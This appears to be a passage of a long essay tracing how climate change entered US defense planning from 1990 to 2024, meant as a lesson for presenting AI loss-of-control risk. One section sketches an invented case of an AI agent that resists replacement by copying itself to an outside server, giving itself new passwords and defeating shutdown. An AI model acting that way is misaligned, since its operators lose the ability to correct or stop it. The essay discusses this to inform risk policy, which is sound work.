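# How Climate Change Became a Defense Planning Concern, and What That Implies for Presenting AI Loss-of-Control Risk

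## What has to happen before a defense establishment treats a risk as its own?

Climate change became a subject of defense planning between about 1990 and 2024. At the start of that period, armed forces mostly left it to environment ministries. By the end, the United States and many of its allies had studied how it would affect their forces, written it into laws and strategies, and begun to plan bases and operations around it. The US Department of Defense dropped the subject in 2025, but other governments kept it. *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026), by the German environment and development group Germanwatch, compared official strategies and risk assessments from six countries, including Germany, Kenya and the Philippines, and found climate change firmly embedded in them.

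This history is of practical use to people who worry about artificial intelligence. They want security institutions (here, defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, and the legislative committees and advisory bodies that direct them) to prepare for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the authority of the people running it. They also fear that these institutions will dismiss them as alarmists. Climate advocates had a similar worry when they approached the same institutions, and for a time they made considerable progress. How much depends on the measure used, since a minister can name a danger in a speech without changing any officer's duties.

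### How a new concern enters defense planning

A concern usually first appears in a threat assessment, in which intelligence or defense staff describe what could harm the country and how. It may then enter strategy documents. The three most important in the United States are the president's National Security Strategy, the defense secretary's National Defense Strategy, and the National Military Strategy of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, officials review all three to produce the Defense Planning Guidance, in which they typically tell the armed services where to invest and cut.

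Funding follows more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* explains that each part of the department projects its forces, personnel and funding five years ahead, and an office for cost assessment reviews the projections. The department's comptroller then checks the detailed estimates that go into the annual budget request. A concern that appears in the strategy but not in these later stages gets no funding and changes little. This happens often enough to bother people inside the system. In 2024 a reform commission recommended replacing the whole process, partly to strengthen the connection between strategy and the allocation of resources (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

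Congress can push from outside by ordering reports in the defense authorization act it passes every year. Each order obliges some office to collect the facts and put its name to them. The act for fiscal year 2020 also defined "climate security" in law as the effects of climate change on things such as military infrastructure, the security of allies, and political violence.

Inside the department, the comparable instrument is the directive, a standing order that sets out which official must do what. In 2016 the Department of Defense issued Directive 4715.21, *Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience*, which made the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics responsible for developing and overseeing climate adaptation policy. According to the Center for Climate & Security (2016), a Washington think tank, it also gave duties to the heads of the services, the chairman of the Joint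 Chiefs and the combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region of the world. David Titley, a retired rear admiral, wrote in *New Department of Defense Directive on Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience* (2016) that the seven-page directive might be the most meaningful climate document the Pentagon had released.

### Five steps of uptake

Uptake means how far an institution has absorbed a risk. It has five steps, and climate change supplies an example of each.

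1. Mention: an official document names the risk. The Pentagon's four-yearly defense reviews of 2010 and 2014 noted that climate change affected training and infrastructure, as Patton recalled in a 2016 briefing.
2. Formal assessment: an office studies what the risk would do to the institution's own missions. The Department of Defense did this in its Climate Risk Analysis of 2021, which it intended to feed into the next National Defense Strategy.
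3. Legal or policy mandate: a law or directive makes someone responsible. Directive 4715.21 did so in January 2016.
4. Routine planning: staff allow for the risk in their ordinary plans. The Pentagon's Climate Adaptation Plan of 2021 aimed at this; a news item from the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing called it a roadmap for operating under changing climate conditions.
5. Budget: the institution spends money that it would otherwise have spent elsewhere or not at all. After devastating forest fires in 2022, Slovenia's defense ministry bought four firefighting planes, a case that Vogler (2024), in *Navigating External and Existential Threats*, describes.

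Institutions do not take these steps in order. The Pentagon published its Climate Risk Analysis five years after Directive 4715.21 had assigned responsibilities. Vogler, a political scientist who uses a similar scale running from awareness through assessment, planning and implementation to evaluation, warns that real policies seldom move along it in a straight line. An institution can also move backward. In August 2025 officials amended the directive and removed climate from its title, which is now *Improving Military Installation and Critical Resources Resilience*, though it still assigns responsibilities.

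Far fewer countries reach the higher steps than the lower ones. Vogler read the security and defense strategies that 27 of NATO's then 31 members had published since 2015. All 27 mentioned climate change or other environmental problems, but five (Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Spain) announced no specific measures. Nineteen planned for direct effects, mostly by preparing to help after disasters, and only 14 planned to cut emissions or protect the environment.

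Strategies are an imperfect guide to what armed forces do, however, and can understate or overstate their response to climate change. Latvia had no measures in its high-level strategy but had bought helicopters that can fight wildfires. Canada has committed more than 26 billion Canadian dollars up to 2042 to North American air defense, for capabilities in its far north. Vogler counts this as a response to the melting Arctic, but Russian missiles might have justified much of the same equipment. Of the five steps, budget is the most convincing sign of uptake and probably the hardest to attribute to any one cause.

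### Why a diffuse risk fits badly

Defense planners are used to dealing with enemies such as rival states. They can estimate a rival's intentions and capabilities, ask what would deter it, and buy forces to match. With climate change, there is nobody to deter. Vogler compares it to a boomerang because the harm returns, through a long chain of causes, to the societies whose emissions started it, which blurs the line between those who cause the harm and those who suffer it.

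Climate change also has no fixed date. Seas rise over decades, but spending to prepare for them has to compete in next year's defense budget with programs that have delivery schedules. In Vogler's comparison of documents from 39 countries, 40 percent of the statements about climate dangers in national security strategies concerned the future, compared with 29 percent in the climate pledges that civil ministries write. A planner who reads that a problem lies in the future has a reason to postpone dealing with it.

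The probability of a security risk can also be hard to estimate. More heatwaves are close to certain, but nobody can put a defensible number on the chance that a drought will help start a war in a particular country, because that depends on the country's politics. Vogler found that defense ministries nonetheless wrote about conflict and migration with more certainty than civil ministries did, and critics have attacked the security case for climate action on this ground.

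It also matters what armed forces can do about a risk. A navy can raise its piers, but it cannot stop the sea from rising. Armed forces can at least reduce their own emissions, and some have tried, though never at the expense of fighting power. Canada's 2017 defense policy promised to cut emissions 40 percent from 2005 levels by 2030 but exempted military fleets. Estonia's defense ministry stated, in bold type, that it would pursue climate goals only where they did not conflict with national defense.

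The last obstacle is bureaucratic. When a risk affects airfields, medical services, intelligence and supply, no single office is responsible for it, so no one argues for it when the budget is short. The 2016 directive assigned that responsibility. France named its deputy chief of staff as climate delegate and gave him an adviser, Bastien Alex. In *Bastien Alex*, a French Ministry of Defence interview about his work, Alex points out that helicopters have some difficulty taking off above 45°C. His example presents climate change as a problem that air commanders already have. Advocates made a similar connection more broadly when they called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning something that worsens existing dangers. According to the Center for Climate & Security (2025), the phrase was politically convenient because it assured defense officials that nobody was asking them to take on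 a new mission.

### What loss of control means

AI loss of control is awkward for planners in some of the same ways, because it need not involve a hostile state and has neither a date nor an agreed probability. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines it as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. Suppose a defense ministry puts an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, in charge of the software for a supply network, and later decides to replace the agent. The agent copies itself to an outside server, gives itself new passwords and keeps rerouting shipments while every attempt to shut it down fails. This scenario is invented, but the institute lists parts of it among behaviors that AI systems have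 already shown, including copying themselves to external servers and circumventing shutdown mechanisms.

Misuse by an adversary is different from loss of control, because a hostile person gives the orders and the system obeys them. An ordinary malfunction is more similar. The agent might send fuel to the wrong port, which nobody wanted, but the staff notice, stop it and restore the earlier settings. This differs from loss of control because people can still correct the system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, uses a broader definition of loss of control, which also includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope or behaves unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity. Many malfunctions would qualify under that wording.

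### A threat to defeat or a risk to manage

Scholars of international relations have two accounts of what happens when security institutions take over an issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the older one, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In Baele and Thomson's summary in *Securitization Theory*, a speaker tells an audience that an issue threatens the survival of something they value, such as the state or the nation, and that only exceptional measures will do. If the audience accepts both claims, the speaker has securitized the issue, which the 1998 book says justifies "actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure". The theory treats calling something a security threat as an act that claims special powers over it. This draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences change the world instead of describing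 it, as "I do" does at a wedding.

Barack Obama's September 2014 speech on Ebola illustrates the parts of the theory. He told Americans that the epidemic could threaten global security if the affected countries broke down. He had already made it a national security priority, and he now announced a military command center in Liberia to support the civilian response. Attempts to turn an issue into a security matter can fail, since much depends on the speaker's standing and the setting. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde often welcomed these failures, because they thought emergencies shut down political argument. Later scholars complained that the theory gave too much weight to speeches. Specialist offices, shared databases and other routine practices can also make an issue a security matter without anyone declaring an emergency, and a seven-page directive is a fair example.

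Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed that treating something as a risk follows a different logic from treating it as a threat. A threat directly causes harm, and the response is to defend against it, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's definition of riskification as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". A navy that expects missiles at one of its ports tries to shoot them down. If it expects higher seas there, it raises the piers and moves the generators uphill, and it continues such work for decades without an enemy to repel or a state of emergency.

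The armed forces' response to climate change looks much more like riskification. The purpose of the 2016 directive was to "assess and manage risks associated with the impacts of climate change". Guidance for chiefs of defense staff from the European Union's Joint Research Centre treats climate change as a matter of risk management throughout. Vogler looked for anything exceptional in how NATO forces responded and concluded that their measures were not even substantial.

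The language was often grander than the measures. The 2022 US National Security Strategy used the vocabulary of securitization when it called climate change "potentially existential for all nations". Methmann and Rothe, in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), found the same mismatch across global climate politics, where apocalyptic images rarely produced extraordinary measures and mostly advanced risk management. They argued that risk management needs these images to make it legitimate. Estève, in *Preparing the French military to a warming world*, found both dramatic framing and risk management in France after the 2015 Paris climate conference. French officers retold familiar stories about migration and armed conflict as climate stories, which gave them urgency. At the same time, they adopted a risk-based approach that later grew to include terrorism and illegal fishing. Estève's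 account suggests that risk management can also expand what armed forces claim as their responsibility.

Both studies rely on what people said and wrote, so neither can settle whether defense planning for climate change would have happened without the alarm about it. They still give reason not to judge the climate case by securitization theory alone. By that theory's test, the attempt to make climate change a security issue largely failed, because no exceptional measures followed. But the same record shows gradual uptake, including assessments, mandates, plans and some spending.

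## By what steps did climate change enter US defense planning?

Congress and base engineers did more than any presidential strategy to bring climate change into US defense planning. Congress wrote the subject into law in 2008, when Pentagon strategists still gave it only a few lines. The planning that followed dealt mostly with bases, training ranges and power supply. The table lists the main events up to the end of 2024 and the step of uptake each one reached.

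| Year | Event | Step of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Naval War College paper on climate change | Mention |
| 1991 | National Security Strategy names climate change | Mention |
| 1992–2001 | Scientists study the environment with classified data (MEDEA) | None |
| 1998 | First Pentagon climate plan | Assessment of emissions only |
| 2008 | Section 951 of the defense authorization act | Legal mandate |
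| 2009–2012 | CIA climate center | Formal assessment |
| 2010, 2014 | Quadrennial Defense Reviews | Mention |
| 2012, 2014 | Adaptation roadmaps | Start of routine planning |
| 2016 | Directive 4715.21 | Policy mandate |
| 2017 | Planning handbook and new building criteria | Routine planning |
| 2017 | Section 335 of the defense authorization act | Legal mandate |
| 2018 | Law requires climate resilience in base master plans | Legal mandate |
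| 2018 onward | Repairs after storms and floods at three bases | Budget |
| 2019 | Report on 79 installations | Formal assessment |
| 2021 | Executive order, risk analysis, intelligence estimate, adaptation plan | Mandate, assessment and routine planning |

### Spy satellites and submarines

During the Cold War, the US armed forces and intelligence agencies collected a lot of environmental data for reasons unrelated to climate. Submarines used sonar to measure the ice above them. The Navy's GEOSAT satellite mapped the height of the sea surface from 1985 to 1990. Reconnaissance satellites photographed the Soviet Union and other countries from 1960 onward, and their pictures also recorded polar ice and wildlife habitats, according to 3 Quarks Daily's *Inside the CIA's Decades-Long Climate Spy Campaign* (2025).

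Civilian scientists wanted this material but could not get it. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter had the CIA look into declassifying some of it, but the agency released nothing. *The MEDEA Program*, by Baker and Zall, describes what changed. Baker helped chair the group that reopened the question, and Zall was the CIA officer who reviewed the secret systems. In 1990 Al Gore, then a senator, asked the agencies to consider releasing environmental information. The Cold War was ending, and the CIA under Robert Gates was looking for new roles. Gates gave Gore a cautiously positive answer in January 1992, and that October the agency set up an Environmental Task Force.

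About 70 scientists received high-level security clearances. In late 1993 the task force became a permanent advisory group, named MEDEA to go with JASON, an older group of scientists who advise the government. In February 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from the earliest spy satellites. The intelligence agencies also agreed to take about 1,800 new pictures of things they did not normally photograph, such as glaciers and moving sea ice, after the oceanographer Walter Munk complained that he could not judge the satellites' value to his field from pictures of military targets.

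Data from Russia and the US Navy more than doubled the information on the Arctic Ocean available to American scientists. With declassified sonar records from submarines, researchers found that the average thickness of sea ice over a large part of the ocean had fallen from 3.64 meters in 1980 to 1.89 meters in 2008.

None of this was yet defense planning, because the CIA lent its equipment to people who studied the climate but did not ask how a changing climate would affect military or intelligence missions. The early MEDEA therefore comes before formal assessment on the scale of uptake, even though it involved more money, secrecy and senior attention than many of the later assessments. It probably influenced planning indirectly, by introducing scientists and officers to each other. David Titley, the admiral who later praised Directive 4715.21, sat on the program's second Navy panel in 2009.

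The government ended MEDEA in 2001, but satellites kept photographing the Arctic sites that its scientists had picked. Baker and Zall say this happened because nobody had remembered to cancel the order. That may be only part of the reason, because according to the National Academies the collection grew from four Arctic sites to six in 2005, so somebody was still managing it. The program restarted in 2008 with Senator Dianne Feinstein's help. *The National Security Impacts of Climate Change* (La Shier and Stanish, 2017) dates the restart to 2010, the year the *New York Times* reported on it. This time the scientists paid more attention to national security and produced reports on subjects such as extreme weather. The program closed again in 2015, after lawmakers argued that the CIA should concentrate on more immediate dangers.

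### The Pentagon's environmental security office

In 1993 the Clinton administration made Sherri Goodman the first deputy under secretary of defense for environmental security. She had come to the subject as a Senate staff member overseeing the plants that made plutonium and other materials for nuclear weapons. In her first year in that job, all of the plants failed on environmental, health or safety grounds.

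Most of Goodman's work at the Pentagon concerned pollution and wildlife. The department was closing many bases and had to clean them up before it could hand them over. It also worked with Norway on the liquid waste from old Russian submarines. In a Columbia Energy Exchange interview, *The U.S. Military is Taking the Fight to Climate Change*, Goodman recalled that the Army once had to stop training because it had failed to protect the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in pine forests on southeastern bases. Even commanders with no particular interest in the bird strongly wanted their training areas back, and soldiers learned to leave the nesting trees standing and use them as obstacles in their exercises.

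Goodman told the program that her staff first thought of climate change mainly as a matter of energy use and emissions, "before we understood the security implications". In 1998 she helped develop the military's first climate plan, which dealt mostly with reducing emissions. The department began to track its emissions and could report some progress, partly because it was closing bases anyway. Further cuts were difficult because aircraft used most of the fuel and every faster or more capable machine seemed to need more of it.

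The Pentagon therefore began with mitigation (cutting the emissions that change the climate) and came to adaptation (preparing for the changed climate) only later. Goodman's account of what people understood at the time is a recollection from 2024, and she has spent much of her career in between promoting the security case. The idea was certainly available earlier. The Center for Climate & Security's *Chronology of Military and Intelligence Concerns About Climate Change* lists a Naval War College paper on climate change from 1990. Peter Gleick, a US water and climate scientist, found that the National Security Strategy first mentioned climate change explicitly in August 1991, in a list of environmental concerns that also included the ozone layer and deforestation. Neither the paper nor the mention in the strategy seems to have led to any work. The chronology lists no further Defense Department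 document until 2003, the year of a Pentagon-sponsored scenario of abrupt climate change.

### A law ahead of the planners

In 2007, a few weeks after a group of retired officers published a report on climate change and national security, the House of Representatives approved a short provision on the same subject. In October, the Senate passed what looked like identical wording, as Lenny (2007) noted on a mailing list about military environmental issues. The provision became section 951 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008* (2008), which took effect on 28 January 2008.

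The text, reproduced in the National Agricultural Law Center's *Climate Change Statutes*, required the next National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy to include guidance for military planners on assessing the risks of climate change to current and future missions, updating defense plans accordingly, and developing the capabilities needed to reduce future impacts. It also required the next Quadrennial Defense Review, a study of strategy and forces that the department then carried out every four years, to examine whether the armed forces could respond to the consequences of climate change, especially natural disasters.

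Congress also required planners to use the mid-range projections in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, or newer mid-range consensus projections. Officers therefore did not have to choose between scientists, and the most extreme projections stayed out of the required baseline. The law still let planners consult other studies of the political and economic effects of climate change.

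The early results were limited. The National Defense Strategy of June 2008 mentioned climate change twice, at the end of a passage about the strategic environment. Five months later, the staff of Joint Forces Command wrote in a document on the future of warfare that scientific conclusions about global warming were "contradictory". *The Climate for Climate Change in the QDR*, a 2009 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, called the strategy's treatment of climate change perfunctory and the Joint Forces Command's false. The think tank had also invited many of the Pentagon's leaders to dinner to discuss what the coming Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) should contain. According to the commentary, some of them, particularly in the ground forces, seemed uncomfortable about treating climate change as a security threat.

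A Pentagon fact sheet for the review suggests why. Officials had distinguished "challenges", such as violent extremists and rising powers, from "trends", which included climate change. Most of the challenges came from people who meant harm, while the trends shaped the setting in which those people acted. A planner could take the trends seriously without considering them military business.

The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review gave climate change much more room than the 2008 National Defense Strategy. It said that climate change does not cause conflict by itself but can act as "an accelerant of instability or conflict". The 2014 review called it a threat multiplier. Both reviews still mainly mentioned the problem, describing it at length but leaving the detailed study of bases and missions to others.

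Intelligence agencies, meanwhile, completed a classified assessment of climate change in 2008, and in 2009 the CIA opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security, which lasted until 2012. Much of the center's work is hard to judge because it was kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2011), which campaigns against unnecessary secrecy, complained that the CIA treated every document from the center as a potential threat to national security. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that opposed the center, also criticized its refusal to release records in *What Scandal?*. Because the center published nothing, it had few ways to win over base commanders or members of Congress, and its secrecy drew criticism from both sides.

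The Pentagon's adaptation roadmaps reached more people. The 2012 roadmap, as excerpted on the environmental news blog Desdemona Despair, says it fulfilled Executive Order 13514, in which President Barack Obama told all federal departments, including agriculture and transportation, to plan for climate change. The 2014 version covered buildings, training areas, supply chains and the department's ability to keep forces ready. In 2016, Directive 4715.21 assigned the resulting duties to named officials.

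Most of the pressure for these steps came from outside the department, first from Congress and then from the White House. When officials had little interest in section 951, they complied with it in a sentence or two. They did more when an order required a document about the department's own property.

### The House vote of July 2017

President Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and soon began to undo Obama's climate policies. That summer Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, got a new climate provision into the annual defense bill. It required the Pentagon to report on the ten most vulnerable bases in each service and on how climate change would affect combatant commanders' plans over 20 years. The Republican-led House Armed Services Committee accepted it by voice vote. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican and longtime Army officer, then moved to strike it on the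 House floor.

Nobody disputed climate science in the House debate transcribed in the Congressional Record as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018* (2017). Perry said he had not come to argue about whether climate change was real. He objected that the military faced the Islamic State, North Korea, China, Iran and Russia, that other agencies existed to deal with the environment, and that officers already filled out too many reports unrelated to defeating an enemy.

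Langevin answered in equally narrow terms. The report concerned readiness, meaning the ability of forces, bases and equipment to carry out their missions. He told members it was "not about causes of climate change", and it set no emissions targets or green energy goals. Elise Stefanik, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee on emerging threats, urged colleagues simply to get the information. Scott Peters, a Democrat from San Diego, argued that members did not have to agree on the causes as long as they agreed with military leaders about the effects. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Republican from Miami, was the only defender of the provision to raise the military's own impact on the environment.

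The presiding member judged that Perry had won the voice vote. Langevin demanded a recorded vote, and the House rejected the amendment by 185 to 234, according to the Congressional Record. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes Down Amendments to Decouple Military from Climate Policy* reports that 46 Republicans and 188 Democrats voted against it. The institute opposes climate regulation, so it had no motive to exaggerate Republican support for the provision.

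A few minutes earlier the House had also rejected, but only by 203 to 218, an amendment that would have barred the Pentagon from buying alternative energy unless it matched conventional energy in cost and capability. Opponents of that amendment also argued from military need. Peters said the Pentagon was not "some kind of tree hugger" and wanted varied energy supplies because they saved lives. The closer result is consistent with the idea that Republicans found it easier to support a study of flooded bases than spending on alternative fuels. Two votes cannot prove this, especially since the energy amendment appealed to members who wanted to save money as well as to those who doubted climate policy.

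Langevin's provision became section 335 of the final act. Its opening findings rely heavily on statements by military leaders. As reprinted in Defense One's *Trump Just Signed a Dire Warning about Climate Change* (2017), they begin with two from Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, and one from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress then declared climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States". According to the American Security Project, a think tank that followed the bill, House and Senate negotiators agreed on the text on 9 November and Trump signed it on 12 December.

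Trump's National Security Strategy appeared within days and dropped climate change as a threat. Obama's 2015 strategy had mentioned it 13 times, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump ditches climate change in new national security strategy*. The January 2018 National Defense Strategy left it out as well. Stefanik and Langevin both signed a letter of protest, quoted in Eos' *Climate Change Is National Security Risk, Congress Members Warn*, that called the omission a significant step backward. For the next few years, these strategies coexisted with a statute that called climate change a direct threat, and the department continued to work on its bases under that statute and the directive.

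### The report on 79 installations

In January 2019, the Pentagon delivered the report that section 335 required. It cost about $329,000, mostly in staff time. The Department of Defense (2019) looked at 79 installations important to its missions and asked the services whether each faced any of five hazards, now or within 20 years.

| Hazard | Installations affected now | Potentially affected within 20 years |
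|---|---|---|
| Recurrent flooding | 53 | 60 |
| Drought | 43 | 48 |
| Wildfires | 36 | 43 |
| Desertification | 6 | 6 |
| Thawing permafrost | 1 | 1 |

Most of the damage was therefore already happening, according to the services' answers. At Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where the land averages three feet above sea level, the water had risen 14 inches since 1930, partly because the ground was sinking. A wildfire at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 2016 burned over 10,000 acres, came very close to two launch complexes and delayed a rocket launch. In the Southeast and Southwest, units were losing significant training and testing time to extreme heat.

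The assessment was crude. The services chose their own sources and marked each hazard as present or absent. The summary table gave no measure of severity, so a base that loses a parking lot at high tide counts the same as one that loses its runway. The department also omitted the ranking that Congress had asked for. PreventionWeb's *USA*, which otherwise welcomed the report, noted the missing list of the ten most vulnerable bases in each service. Members of Congress could have used a ranking to ask why one base received money and another did not. The report also covered only 79 of the 293 active installations that La Shier and Stanish count for the Army, Navy and Air Force.

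### Did the storms change anything?

Three disasters struck military bases while the Pentagon was preparing this report or shortly after it came out. Hurricane Florence hit Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, in September 2018. A month later Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, and in March 2019 floodwater covered part of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that runs US nuclear forces. The Department of Defense (2021) wrote in the foreword to its climate adaptation plan that recent hurricanes on the East Coast and floods in the Midwest had done billions of dollars in damage to facilities that house key capabilities.

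The Pentagon began planning for climate change before the storms, which suggests that they did not prompt it to do so. When Florence made landfall, Directive 4715.21 was more than two years old and Section 335 had been law for nine months. About a month earlier, on 13 August 2018, Trump had signed a defense act that required the services to consider "energy and climate resiliency efforts" in the master plan of every major installation, according to Winston & Strawn's *Defense Spending Bill Requires Military to Prepare for Climate Change* (2018). Shana Udvardy, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in Greentech Media's *Trump Signs Military Funding Bill That Included Focus on Energy* that no earlier defense authorization act had defined energy and climate resilience.

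The January 2019 report also shows that the hurricanes did little to change work already under way. Officials listed Tyndall among the places where hurricanes had damaged infrastructure and delayed training, tests and space launches, but they did not add hurricane winds to the five hazards. Their table had no separate row for the Marine Corps, which owned Camp Lejeune.

The disasters mattered more for money and argument. They confirmed what earlier laws and directives had assumed, and they probably made spending easier to justify. The government had to pay for repairs, and a base that needs rebuilding can be rebuilt higher and stronger. Goodman observed that a bad storm is sometimes the motivation for doing this. By 2021 the Pentagon was citing the losses on the first page of its adaptation plan as proof that it knew the risk firsthand. But a new president had also taken office by then, so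 nobody can say how much of the later activity the storms would have produced without him.

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14008 on 27 January 2021, a week after his inauguration. It called for the Pentagon's Climate Risk Analysis and a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint judgment by US intelligence agencies. Both appeared that October. The Pentagon produced its adaptation plan in the same period, and each military service later published its own climate strategy. By the end of 2024, climate change had reached every step of uptake in the United States at least once, and Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, was calling it an existential threat.

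### What the planning consisted of

The day-to-day work was less dramatic than Austin's language. In January 2017 the Naval Facilities Engineering Command published a handbook for the people who draw up base development plans. Its worksheets let planners record the expected climate impacts at a site and compare the costs of ways to address them. The handbook fit into bases' existing planning process and required no new office or budget line. That October the Pentagon changed its construction criteria so that designers of new and renovated buildings would account for climate impacts.

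The new criteria came nine months into Trump's presidency and two months before the strategy that omitted climate change, and engineers continued to follow them. The 2019 report describes further work of the same kind. The Army set requirements for energy and water security on its bases. Range managers began to schedule exercises outside the seasons when bad weather was most likely. At Fort Greely in Alaska, where the Army had built training ranges on frozen ground, staff needed to predict where the ground would thaw.

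Regional commands also had to plan for climate change, though the results are harder to see. In 2024 Goodman said that the Pentagon was conducting war games in every region to study how climate change could affect operations there, and that all installations now had plans for resilient infrastructure. She had long advocated the program, so hers is not an independent assessment, and the existence of plans does not show that projects such as seawalls have been funded.

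Energy supply was the other large area, though the military's reasons had little to do with the climate. Bases depend on the civilian power grid, but one with its own solar panels, batteries and local network (a microgrid) can keep working if a storm or an attack cuts the power. The 2018 act reflects this priority. Its definition of energy and climate resiliency begins with preparing for "utility disruptions" and then mentions changing environmental conditions. In Iraq and Afghanistan, trucks carrying fuel and water were exposed to roadside bombs, so using less fuel, which Goodman's book describes as "less fuel, more fight", also put fewer drivers at risk.

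### Why adaptation went further than cutting emissions

The preference is clearest in the laws. Section 335 covered vulnerable bases and set no emissions targets, as Langevin had promised. The legal definition of climate security that Congress adopted for fiscal year 2020 leaves out the military's own emissions. Section 951 is a partial exception because it directed planners to work with allies on "climate mitigation strategies", but it set no target. Langevin told the House in 2017 that existing law barred the department from buying alternative fuel in bulk unless its full cost was competitive.

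The budget evidence supports the same conclusion. The most visible spending was on damage that had already happened, and almost all the programs in the 2019 report aimed to keep bases and training ranges usable. The share spent on each purpose can't be reliably calculated, because a raised floor is part of the price of a new hangar, and a microgrid may both protect a base from power cuts and reduce its emissions. The Office of Senator Warren's *DoD Climate Resiliency and Readiness Act Section-by-Section Summary* describes a bill that would have required the Pentagon to request dedicated funding each year for adapting to climate risks and mitigating them, which its sponsors evidently thought the regular budget lacked.

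Under Biden, the Pentagon adopted goals for net-zero emissions and experimented with hybrid vehicles, cleaner aviation fuel and more efficient aircraft designs. Goodman describes the aim as reducing emissions in a way that better meets the military mission, which also limited the cuts the Pentagon could make. Hybrid vehicles fit this aim because they are quieter, which helps soldiers avoid detection. Grounding tanker aircraft would cut emissions a great deal, but commanders would not accept it because it would hurt the mission.

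An institution has good reasons to take up the part of a problem that lies within its mission, because its officers have authority over that part and can see the results. A base commander who pays for a floodwall gets a base that still works after the next storm. Spending the same money on cutting emissions would spread the benefit across the world, and the base would still flood. Adaptation also uses skills the institution already has, such as building, supplying and repairing, and it gives opponents less to attack. Perry could call a climate report a distraction, but he would have had more trouble objecting to the Navy learning which of its piers were flooding.

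The Pentagon dealt with a smaller problem than the one climate advocates brought to it. Every measure in the 2019 report could succeed without slowing the warming. The Pentagon was also selective about which effects of climate change it planned for. Its leaders often cited natural disasters abroad as one of the main ways climate change would burden the armed forces, as General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did in November 2018. Yet the report that quotes him also states that the department does not develop its force structure for foreign disaster relief. It provides that relief with the aircraft, ships and engineers it already has for fighting wars.

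## Why was a 2003 Pentagon scenario disowned and a 2007 report by retired officers taken up?

In October 2003, two consultants wrote a report for the Pentagon describing a scenario in which abrupt climate change leads to war across much of the world by 2030. Four months later, the official who had commissioned it told reporters that much of it was speculation. In April 2007, eleven retired generals and admirals published a report on the same subject for much the same readers. Within a month, three of them testified before an appreciative Senate committee. The officers made more limited forecasts than the consultants and recommended steps the Pentagon could take. Congress was also much more receptive by then, so timing may explain some of their report's success.

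### The scenario of 2003

Andrew Marshall had run the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small internal think tank, since 1973. In the Fortune article *The Pentagon's Weather Nightmare*, Stipp (2004) described him as an 82-year-old "Yoda" with an outsized influence on defense policy. Marshall had noticed new research on abrupt climate change and asked Peter Schwartz, a former head of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, what it could mean for national security. Schwartz wrote the report with Doug Randall, his colleague at Global Business Network, a California firm specializing in scenarios (accounts of possible futures that organizations use to test their plans). The Pentagon paid about $100,000 for the report, according to the Associated Press.

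Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario*, supposed that an abrupt cooling from the climate's past would happen again, starting in 2010. A current in the Atlantic carries warm water north from the tropics. In the north the water cools, grows denser and sinks, which draws more warm water after it. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so enough melting ice and rain could stop the sinking and cut off the heat. Something like this probably happened about 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by roughly 5°F after a long warm spell and Europe had severe winters.

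In the scenario, average temperatures fall by up to 6°F in northern Europe and up to 5°F in North America and Asia over the next decade. Drought lasts most of the decade in important farming regions. Food, water and energy run short, and the planet can no longer support its population. The United States and Australia turn themselves into fortresses, hungrier countries fight their neighbors, and more governments build nuclear weapons.

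The step from shortage to war is the weakest part of the scenario. Schwartz and Randall took it largely from the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argued that people who must choose between starving and raiding will raid. Much of his evidence concerned hunter-gatherers, tribes and early states, and he thought that modern states had steadily reduced the death toll from war. Schwartz and Randall mentioned a long academic debate about whether scarcity causes wars between states, then wrote that "it seems undeniable" that severe environmental problems would escalate conflict.

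They were more careful about the climate itself, at least at first. On the opening page, they warned that the scientists they had consulted considered the scenario extreme in two ways, because the changes would probably affect a few regions instead of the whole globe and might be considerably smaller. They called their scenario "not the most likely" and the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small". They wanted to dramatize what could happen to an unprepared society, and said they were not predicting how the climate would change.

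Other passages undercut these warnings. The caption to a graph of ocean salinity says that a collapse of the circulation "may be imminent". Near the end, the report tells readers to ask when abrupt change will happen instead of whether. It also gives specific years for events. Anyone who turned straight to its chart of future conflicts would have read that Russia joins the European Union in 2018, with no "might" or "could".

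### What became of the dated events

| Date in the scenario | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A storm breaks through Dutch levees and makes The Hague unlivable | The Hague stayed habitable |
| By 2010 | Levees fail near Sacramento, creating an inland sea and disrupting southern California's water supply | No inland sea formed |
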